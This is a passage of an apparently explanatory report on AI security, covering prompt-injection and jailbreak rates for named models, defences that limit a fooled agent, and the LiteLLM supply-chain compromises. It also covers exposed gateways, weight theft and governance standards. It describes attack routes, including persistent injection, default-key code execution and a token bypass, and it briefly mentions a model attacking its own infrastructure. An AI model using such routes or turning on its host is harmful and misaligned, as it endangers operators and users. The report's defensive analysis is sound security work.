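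Newer models are similarly vulnerable, at least to jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models, including Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed, and most successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts.

Since people find attacks that automated tests miss, AI companies need a way to receive reports of these attacks. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Vendors were more likely to accept reports of model extraction (90%) than of prompt injection (71%).

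### Injection figures for current models

Developers now publish prompt injection results for their own models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

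Later Claude models did much better on a different test. Gray Swan, a security company, built it with British and American government institutes, using 1,804 attacks that people had written for public competitions. It covers 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer. The figures, from Anthropic's September system card, are the chances that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

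| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

This test uses a fixed set of attacks, and it is demanding because Gray Swan chose ones that had worked on several models. Models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on it because people tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means Fable 5.1 faced only attacks written for other models. On the other hand, the test left out Anthropic's special safeguards against injection, and these might have lowered the rates further.

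Anthropic also runs adaptive tests. In one on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the older Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

OpenAI's models resist direct injection better than indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 97.13% figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's safety report. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so these figures can't show whose models are safer.

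### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Even a low success rate may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Halving the rate to 0.5% still leaves a 78% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Real attempts are not fully independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would have made success against Opus 4.6 practically certain long before the 200th attempt. Persistence still clearly helps, since the success rate against Fable 5.1 was ten times as high after 15 attempts as after one.

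A company therefore also needs limits that still work when an attack on the model succeeds. David C recommends putting them in ordinary software, which applies fixed rules regardless of the injected text. He cites the principle that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the broadband company's price list or send mail from its accounts, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

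The company could apply this principle by dividing the work between two models. The first reads the customer's email but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with a customer number and a type of request from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks that the number belongs to the sender, then passes the form to an agent that can act only on that customer's account. An instruction hidden in the email might make the first model select a refund when the customer wanted a new router, but it can't provide access to the price list. The drawback is that a person has to handle any request that doesn't fit the form.

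In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents as the field's third most important need. The report discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

Marking, filters and training reduce the chance that an injection succeeds, but they don't eliminate it. Even filters that check an agent's actions can fail, because the model judging those actions can make mistakes. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat its input and action filters independently. If each missed 10% of attacks, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But Nasr and colleagues got past several filters at once, so a company shouldn't assume that the mistakes are unrelated.

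Restricting an agent's tools, data and recipients limits the damage a successful injection can do. Account checks make it harder to start extracting a model, while rate limits and bans reduce how much an attacker can copy. Attackers usually have to refine an injection over several tries, so monitoring for failed tool calls may expose them early. If an attack succeeds, logs of what the agent did help the company work out what it has lost. David C suggests that a job may not be suitable for a language model at all if the company couldn't accept the worst that an agent might still do.

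## Infrastructure security

This dimension covers the computers, networks, software packages, credentials and connectors that AI systems rely on. A package is code that developers download and build into their own programs, and a connector links a model to a tool such as a mailbox or a database. An intruder who breaks into this layer may not need to manipulate the model. For example, a thief with the agent's password can open the broadband company's order database directly.

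Securing AI infrastructure is mostly the same as securing any other computer system, but AI adds some valuable targets. A file of model weights may have cost many millions of dollars to produce, and a single program often holds the access keys to every model and tool a company uses.

### How duties depend on hosting

The share of this infrastructure that a company must protect depends on how it gets its models. Contracts differ, but they usually divide the duties as follows.

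| What needs protection | Self-hosted model | Model on a cloud platform | Model bought as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and physical network | The company | The cloud provider | The seller |
| Serving software and its updates | The company | Mostly the cloud provider | The seller |
| Weights | The company | The cloud provider, with the company if it supplies its own fine-tuned model | The seller |
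| Packages in the company's own applications | The company | The company | The company |
| Credentials, connectors and agents' permissions | The company | The company | The company |

The last two rows are the same in every column because even a company that buys all its models builds its applications from third-party packages and decides what its agents can access. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 could therefore hurt companies that had never run their own models.

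### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that connects a company's applications to models from more than 100 providers. It can hold the company's keys for all of those providers. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that Wiz, a cloud security company, finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments.

The attack started with another program, Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers run to find security flaws in their software. Akamai reports that on 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used a stolen access token to put malicious code into the component that runs Trivy during automated builds, altering 76 of the component's 77 version labels. LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to an exact version, and it ran a compromised copy.

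LiteLLM could have stopped the attack here by pinning to a hash, which changes if the code does. Developers often pin to a version label instead, but the attackers had changed what nearly all the labels pointed to. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python developers download packages, recommends pinning to a hash.

The malicious scanner then found LiteLLM's publishing credentials. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every build step ran in one shared environment, where long-lived passwords for publishing new versions were stored in settings that any program could read. If LiteLLM had run the scan and the publishing step in separate environments, the scanner would have found no publishing password to steal. Short-lived credentials would also have made theft harder. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers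 system, the build system proves its identity for each release and receives a token that soon expires, so a thief has to use it almost immediately.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the second version had no matching release in LiteLLM's public source code, which suggests that the attackers uploaded it directly.

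Anyone who installed LiteLLM without pinning it could now receive malware. Two user-side controls would have prevented this. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, so the installer doesn't pick up new releases automatically. A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, for example three days. PyPI removed the malicious versions well within that time.

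The malware collected cloud and database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and anything else that looked like a secret. It then encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a lookalike of LiteLLM's real address. In version 1.82.7, the malware was in LiteLLM's gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for an unrelated program. Restricting build machines to a short list of approved addresses could have blocked the transfer, even though the lookalike might fool a person reading the logs.

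On systems that used Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, the malware also tried to read every secret in the group and install a backdoor on each machine. This required an account with broad permissions. If the account had been limited to one application's secrets, the malware could have read only those.

### Detection and reach

People found the malware quickly because its creators had made a mistake, without which the theft might have continued for much longer. Six minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8, a plugin in a FutureSearch engineer's code editor downloaded it as part of another package. The malware started a second copy of Python, which triggered the malware again and started a third, and so on until the laptop froze. The engineer investigated with Claude Code and alerted PyPI, as FutureSearch later showed in a transcript.

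Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's timing is probably more accurate, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its higher download count fits the longer period. At PyPI's average of about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads, even if all of them were malicious.

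PyPI estimated from these figures that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. Many companies could have installed a malicious version without knowing that they used LiteLLM. Companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway and its dependencies, were unaffected because its makers had pinned the packages inside.

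The number of victims is still unclear. Automated builds may download the same package many times a day, so the number of infected machines could be lower than the 119,000 downloads. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the threat intelligence firm CloudSEK had linked about 434,000 captured files to more than 2,500 organisations. These organisations' secrets may have leaked, but they are not confirmed victims.

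TechRadar reports 434,000 affected build pipelines, but it probably mistook the number of files for the number of pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that a second firm, Hudson Rock, counted 433,909 files, of which 118,829 were copies of data from build machines.

Stolen credentials stay dangerous until someone revokes them. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found they still worked, although the organisation they came from said it had replaced them.

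### Agents' credentials and the second compromise

An agent's account is a non-human identity, and the usual rule for such accounts is least privilege, which means each gets only the access its task needs. For example, an agent that answers billing questions needs to read one customer's bills at a time, but not to see the address book or delete invoices.

Developers often give an agent their own credentials to save time. LiteLLM did this with an experimental platform whose agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents had a token for the account of the person who owned LiteLLM's whole organisation on GitHub, which hosts its code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes what followed.

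On 27 May 2026, someone accidentally published the platform's master key in a public file. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the platform and take the owner's token. If the key had expired after 90 days, it would have been useless by late August.

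The token gave the attacker control of all LiteLLM's code. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, in which a user confirms a login with a second proof such as a phone, so the attacker did not need one. The attacker also stole tokens from two engineers by planting instructions in LiteLLM's automated builds.

The attacker still had to get past LiteLLM's release process. They tried to change it through the normal route but couldn't get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to switch the protection off. Publishing normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

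On 21 October, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0, so a signature check would have passed it. This time the official Docker images were also affected, although LiteLLM says the private edition for enterprise customers was not. The PyPI copy was available for about 1 hour 43 minutes and the Docker images for about 2 hours 40 minutes. A user with a lock file or a three-day cooldown on new releases would still have been safe.

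After March, LiteLLM had started to isolate its builds and replace its permanent publishing passwords. These sensible repairs protected the publishing system from a compromised package, but in October the attacker had the authority to change the publishing system itself. An outside audit didn't prevent the compromise either. On 8 September, LiteLLM had announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an auditor examines how a company's controls worked over several months.

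A token that let the agents propose changes to only one code repository would have been much less useful to the attacker, who might still have used that repository's build jobs to steal its secrets. A company therefore has to limit what an agent's account can trigger as well as what it can read.

Identifying the person an agent is acting for also helps. Suppose the broadband company's finance and sales teams share an agent that always uses one powerful account. A salesperson may be able to get payroll figures from it, and the logs will show only that the agent requested them. If each request identifies the person who made it, the database can apply that person's permissions and record their name.

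### Exposed servers

An inference server is exposed if anyone on the internet can send it requests. People sometimes put one online for a quick test and forget to require a password. A stranger can then run the model at the company's expense, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking, or look for a way into the rest of the company's network.

Shriki tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no login. LiteLLM lets administrators add guardrails, small programs that check prompts and answers. An intruder with the default key could submit their own program as a guardrail, and the server would run it with full control of the machine. The intruder could then steal the credentials for the company's cloud account.

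Another flaw affected gateways whose owners had set a proper key. LiteLLM has a separate login check for connectors. If a token failed this check, the software treated it as a token for an outside service such as GitHub and let the request through. Even the single letter "a" worked as a token. An intruder could then use some of the company's connected tools, for example to query a database, depending on how the company had configured them.

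Wiz sells cloud security and gains from alarming findings, but it has good evidence that this flaw matters. It recorded attackers exploiting the flaw on decoy servers, and the US government's cybersecurity agency added this one to a public list of flaws that attackers already use. LiteLLM has released patches for both flaws.

The remedies are simple and require no knowledge of AI. A gateway that serves only the company's own applications can run on a private network, and the software can block startup until someone replaces the default key.

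### Isolation between tenants

Cloud providers run several customers' workloads on the same hardware to save money. Each customer is called a tenant, and isolation means that one tenant can't read or change another's data.

Providers often use containers to separate customers on the same machine. A container packages a program with its files but shares the operating system with other containers, so a flaw in the shared software can affect every customer on the machine. In July 2025, Wiz researchers reported such a flaw in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run. A malicious customer could take control of the host machine with a three-line container file. Virtual machines are usually safer than containers because each has its own operating system.

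A company that handles sensitive data can rent machines that it doesn't share with other customers. This costs more, and the company still has to trust the cloud provider.

### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing is meant to reduce how much a company has to trust the administrators of the machines that process its data. Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but the data normally has to be unencrypted in memory while a processor works on it, and an administrator could read it there. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the contents of memory encrypted and decrypts them only inside a protected area of the chip.

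Before sending anything secret, the model's owner needs to know what software is running in the chip's protected area. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware, a step called attestation. The owner's key server compares the hash with the expected one and, if they match, releases the key that decrypts the weights. If the cloud provider has altered the serving software, the hashes won't match and the weights stay encrypted.

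Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. If the broadband company approves a serving program with a flaw, the chip will attest to that program, and an attacker who exploits the flaw gets inside the protected area. Encrypted memory would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware, because the malware ran as part of a program that its victims had chosen to install. Neither attestation nor encrypted memory prevents prompt injection.

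An attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the hardware too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They used it to recover signing keys that would let an attacker fake an attestation. Cloud customers can't inspect the provider's building, so they still depend on its physical security and staff.

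Even so, the leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance among the field's priorities. It did not make the top six for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper projects such as a library of trusted security tools ranked higher.

### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. They can keep using it after the developer has fixed the leak, because the developer can't revoke copied weights the way it can a stolen password.

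*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for protection against theft of model weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Example of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
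| 1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion |

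A company reaches maturity level 4 by measuring its practices, but it reaches RAND's level 4 only if its defences would probably defeat a state agency's ordinary operation. RAND's standard is closer to what a company wants to know, but much harder to establish, since few companies can hire a hundred experts to attack them for a year. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues considered RAND's level 5 unachievable at the time.

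Developers have since built the idea into their safety policies. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, with higher levels for more dangerous abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard required two people to approve sensitive access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop a state that targeted it specifically.

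Limiting how fast data can leave the servers makes a large model slow to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. However, the limit has to leave room for the answers sent to paying customers, and a patient thief could hide the stolen weights in that traffic.

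In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights as something the field needed to develop, and ranked it eighth in importance. Their first priority is a government strategy to deter theft and sabotage, because they judge that no company can handle the threat from states alone. They also list the risk that an advanced model might attack the infrastructure it runs on. Speed limits and two-person approval would help there too.

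Security has begun to affect training schedules. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is enough to fix known weaknesses in accounts and networks but not to design new secure hardware, which takes years.

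### The pace of patching

AI has made it faster to find flaws in software. Shriki's team used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for the flaws described above. Defenders benefit if they find and fix a flaw first, but a public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

Suppose an attacker needs a month to turn a patch into a working attack. A company that installs updates every two weeks will be protected in time. If an AI agent can do this in a day, the same update schedule may leave the company open to attack for up to 13 days.

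In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry that gives some organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public receives them (LiteLLM, 2026). This should help the organisations that have access, but everyone else waits longer for the fixes, and the early copies may leak. LiteLLM says it will still publish every fix eventually.

Fast patching also conflicts with other controls. A three-day cooldown would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM releases, but it would also delay urgent fixes. PyPI's solution is to combine the cooldown with a scanner that lets known security updates through. Rushing fixes can also weaken review, as when LiteLLM loosened its approval rule in October to release them sooner.

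Patches can also cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) described a run of failures between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such patching. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

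A company can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to restore the old version. It can also schedule patches by urgency. A flaw that attackers are already using against an internet-facing gateway may justify an hour of downtime, while one in an isolated test machine can wait for the next routine update.

### Evidence on individual controls

The LiteLLM cases suggest which controls would have helped, but the right control is easy to pick in hindsight. Insurers have broader evidence because they know how their customers described their security and which customers later made a claim.

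Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, found in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) that companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems, known as hardening, were about six times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that didn't. Companies that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have an incident, but only 24% of companies did so. Two-factor authentication was associated with a smaller reduction, by a factor of 1.4, and only when companies used it for all their critical systems and data.

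These figures are correlations. A company that hardens every server probably also has a larger security team and better backups, so hardening alone may not explain the sixfold difference. The companies also reported their own controls, and such reports tend to be too favorable. If companies with weak security claimed controls they didn't have, the study may even understate how well the controls work.

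Woods and Seymour reviewed several such studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024). They found the most consistent support for reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet, followed by prompt patching. Agreement between the studies is reassuring because the insurers and researchers had different customers and data. But careful companies tend to do many things well at once, so it is still hard to isolate the effect of any one measure.

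Much of this evidence should carry over to AI systems. Operators fix a LiteLLM gateway with a default key the same way they fix any other exposed server. Package attacks also work the same way whether the package connects to a language model or a payment system. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's models without that package. Depending on fewer packages would have protected any other software equally well.

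There is less evidence about agents. Hardening and patching are meant to keep intruders out, but an agent that follows an injected instruction is already inside and uses a valid account. Least privilege should limit the damage, but the insurance studies mostly cover companies from before agents were common. They provide the least evidence about the theft of model weights, because few of those companies had weights a state would want, and no one would file a claim if a state copied weights undetected.

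## Governance and compliance

Shortly before the October attack, someone at LiteLLM used their authority to relax the company's rule for approving releases. Governance sets out who may make such decisions about AI, who is accountable for the results, and how to check that people follow these arrangements. Compliance means meeting external rules, such as laws, contracts and the standards customers ask for.

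A twelve-person start-up can have governance without compliance. Its founder approves each AI tool, one engineer is responsible for it, and they review its permissions together every month. But they have never signed the data processing contract that European data protection law requires them to have with the supplier.

Compliance without governance is easier to miss. A large company may hold a security certificate, with policies that a consultant wrote and an auditor accepted, while nobody on duty at the weekend knows who is allowed to switch off the customer assistant. Companies also choose which parts of the business a certificate covers, so a valid certificate may not cover the assistant.

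### One tool from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose the manager of the broadband company's hardship team wants to buy an assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies about payment plans. She first enters it in the AI inventory, the company's list of the AI systems it uses. The entry gives the assistant's purpose, supplier, underlying model and connected accounts, and names her as its owner.

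An AI inventory usually fails because some systems are never recorded in it. A supplier may add an AI feature to software the company already has, without anyone proposing a new system, and staff may use shadow AI without recording it. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, point out that tools people reach through a consumer website don't appear on standard asset registers. They base their account of how governance fails on a literature review and have yet to test it with interviews and case studies.

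The manager and the data protection officer then classify the data. They record each type of data the assistant will handle, how sensitive it is and where it will go. A common mistake is to classify the fields on a form and forget the free text, where people asking for a payment plan write about cancer and divorce. European law gives health data extra protection. The assistant's drafts and the supplier's logs will contain the same details as the free text, so they need the same classification.

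Next, the security team reviews the supplier by asking whether it trains models on customers' emails, how long it keeps prompts, which company runs the underlying model and how quickly the supplier would report a breach. The team records the answers in a supplier assessment. The important ones should also go into the contract, because a promise in a questionnaire is hard to enforce.

According to Salahuddin and colleagues, government buyers usually weigh cost, the vendor's stability and its performance under the contract, but not how long an AI service keeps data or how well it withstands attack. Existing supplier controls are also designed for acquiring a piece of software, whereas this company will be sending emails to a live model over the internet. The supplier can replace that model overnight, leaving the company with an assessment of a product it no longer uses. The LiteLLM case showed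 that an auditor's report is not a safe substitute for such an assessment.

Someone senior enough to reject the tool should now decide whether its benefit justifies the remaining risk. For example, an instruction hidden in an email could make the assistant put another customer's details into a draft. Preferably, the manager who wants the tool should not make the decision, because customers would suffer most of the harm. The risk register records the decision, the reasons for it, who made it and when it will be reviewed.

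In a weak process, a committee "notes" the risk but nobody accepts it. Salahuddin and colleagues describe a related problem in public bodies, which they call a governance vacuum. Frontline staff's use of AI falls outside the formal remits of the IT, security, legal and procurement teams.

The company approves the assistant for a year on three conditions: it may read only the hardship mailbox, it may not send anything, and the supplier must delete prompts after 30 days. The approval record lists these conditions and how the company enforces each one. The typical failure is a condition that is recorded but not enforced. If the assistant's account has permission to send mail, the ban on sending holds only as long as nobody changes a setting and no injected instruction gets through.

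Approval can also take too long. An employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a new policy takes months or years, a gap that Salahuddin and colleagues call speed asymmetry. In their example, UK civil servants were already widely using generative AI tools to draft policy and letters when the Cabinet Office warned them in 2023 not to enter sensitive data. A faster approval process for low-risk tools would narrow the gap, but it needs a clear rule about which tools qualify.

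Once the assistant is running, its owner checks every quarter that the conditions still hold. A dated review records the account's actual permissions, the number of users, the model version and any blocked attacks. Reviews tend to miss gradual changes. For example, six months in, someone connects the assistant to the billing system so that it can look up balances, and a few weeks later someone else lets it change them. Each step seems small, and nobody asks for a new decision from the person who accepted the risk when the tool could only write drafts.

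If something goes wrong, one named person needs the authority to shut the assistant down without calling a meeting. The incident plan records that person's name, a deputy, and a contact at the supplier, and an incident log records what people did and when. The company has to act quickly because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives it 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator. A plan can fail simply because the named person has left, or because the company assumed the supplier kept the logs and the supplier deleted them after a week.

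When the company stops using the assistant, it has to cancel the assistant's credentials, delete any copied emails and get the supplier's written confirmation that it has deleted its own copies. A withdrawal record lists these actions with dates. Companies often remove the tool from employees' screens but leave its account working, and LiteLLM's forgotten master key shows the harm a leftover credential can cause.

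### Laws and voluntary standards

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law but not for ignoring a voluntary standard, although a customer can write the standard into a contract and sue if the company breaches it. The table lists the main rules relevant to AI security.

| Rule | Status | Who it is for | What it asks for in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resilience against attacks, including poisoning and adversarial inputs |
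| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law; applies since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, incident reports, adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Law; applies since May 2018 | Organisations that handle personal data | Security appropriate to the risk, with regular testing |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary; certificate available | Any organisation | A management system for information security |
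| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; certificate available | Organisations that build or use AI | A management system for AI, including its risks to people |
| NIST profiles | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation | Outcomes to aim for in managing AI risk and cybersecurity |
| UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems | Baseline security from design to disposal |
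| AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary | Model developers, cloud providers, and companies that build or use AI applications | 247 control objectives |

Of the three legal provisions, only GDPR Article 32 clearly applies to the hardship assistant. It requires security measures that suit the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art, and gives encryption and the ability to restore data after an incident as examples. The article doesn't mention AI, but a regulator investigating a leak through the assistant would ask whether the company's precautions were reasonable for emails about illness and debt.

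The AI Act's security duties depend on what a system is used for. An assistant that only drafts letters is probably not high-risk. If a company later used it to score customers' creditworthiness, it would probably become high-risk, because the Act lists that use in Annex III. Article 15 would then bind the provider, normally the company that developed the system and put it on the market.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, measures must address poisoned data, poisoned model components, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make a model err. The last category probably covers prompt injection, which the article does not name. An introductory passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that providers should consider the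 underlying computer infrastructure. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* reports that lawyers and researchers still disagree about whether Article 15 requires organisational measures as well as technical ones.

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some older systems could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 15.

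Late standards were one reason for the delay. Harmonised standards are those the EU has officially recognised for showing compliance. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming that it complies. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. So providers know that their security must be "appropriate" but have no officially recognised description of what that means for AI.

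The amending law says that high-risk systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that act's conditions, so providers don't have to prove the same thing twice. This route helps with AI-specific attacks only if the product's declaration of conformity covers them.

Article 55 applies to far fewer companies, those that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers must test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage, extends that protection to the model's whole life where appropriate. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice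 to show that they comply, as the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they do. The EU could not fine these providers until August 2026.

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are management system standards, under which an organisation sets a policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The first applies this cycle to information security and the second to AI, including matters outside security such as fairness. They share a structure, so a company that already uses ISO/IEC 27001 can add ISO/IEC 42001 without rebuilding everything. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS* treats ISO/IEC 27001 as the better foundation for Article 15 of the EU AI Act, with extra controls for AI, and warns that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all the EU's requirements.

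The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary frameworks and adapts them to particular subjects in documents called profiles. Its 2024 profile for generative AI extends its AI Risk Management Framework. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a second profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

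The British government published its AI security code in January 2025. The last of its 13 principles covers the disposal of data and models. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification on the code, and then a European Standard, EN 304 223. EN 304 223 isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it may be good practice but doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

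### What the frameworks leave out

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much more detailed. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives, 13 of them on model security, in 18 domains, and a questionnaire with 320 questions. A company can publish its answers in the alliance's registry or pay for an outside audit. The alliance also compared each control with other frameworks.

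| Framework | Controls it fully covers | Controls it partly covers | Controls it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

Of the alliance's 247 controls, 85 have no counterpart in the AI Act, and many of these are ordinary measures such as securing data centres. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the AI Act a company would satisfy by adopting all 247. The alliance also has an interest in finding gaps that its own catalogue fills. ISO/IEC 42001's high figure may be partly due to its general wording, since a broad requirement to manage risks can match many specific controls.

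Salahuddin and colleagues compared five frameworks, including both ISO standards, with a list of failures they had compiled. They found that none dealt with shadow AI or missing ownership in enough detail for a public body to act on. They mistakenly credit NIST's AI framework with an "Explain" function just after listing its four functions, none of which has that name. But their main criticism fits the process above, in which a tool that nobody proposes never reaches the first step.

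Academic work on AI governance has a similar bias. *AI Governance Risk Tiering for Sustainable Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reviewed 95 studies and found that privacy and ethics dominate most frameworks, while security controls are underdeveloped or absent. A company that carefully followed such a framework could have a thorough fairness policy for the hardship assistant but no limit on which mailboxes the assistant can read.

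### Governance and readiness

In December 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance announced evidence linking mature governance to AI readiness and responsible innovation. The survey behind *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) received 300 online responses from IT and security professionals that summer. Google Cloud paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

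The survey asked how far organisations had got with AI policies, and what they were doing with AI.

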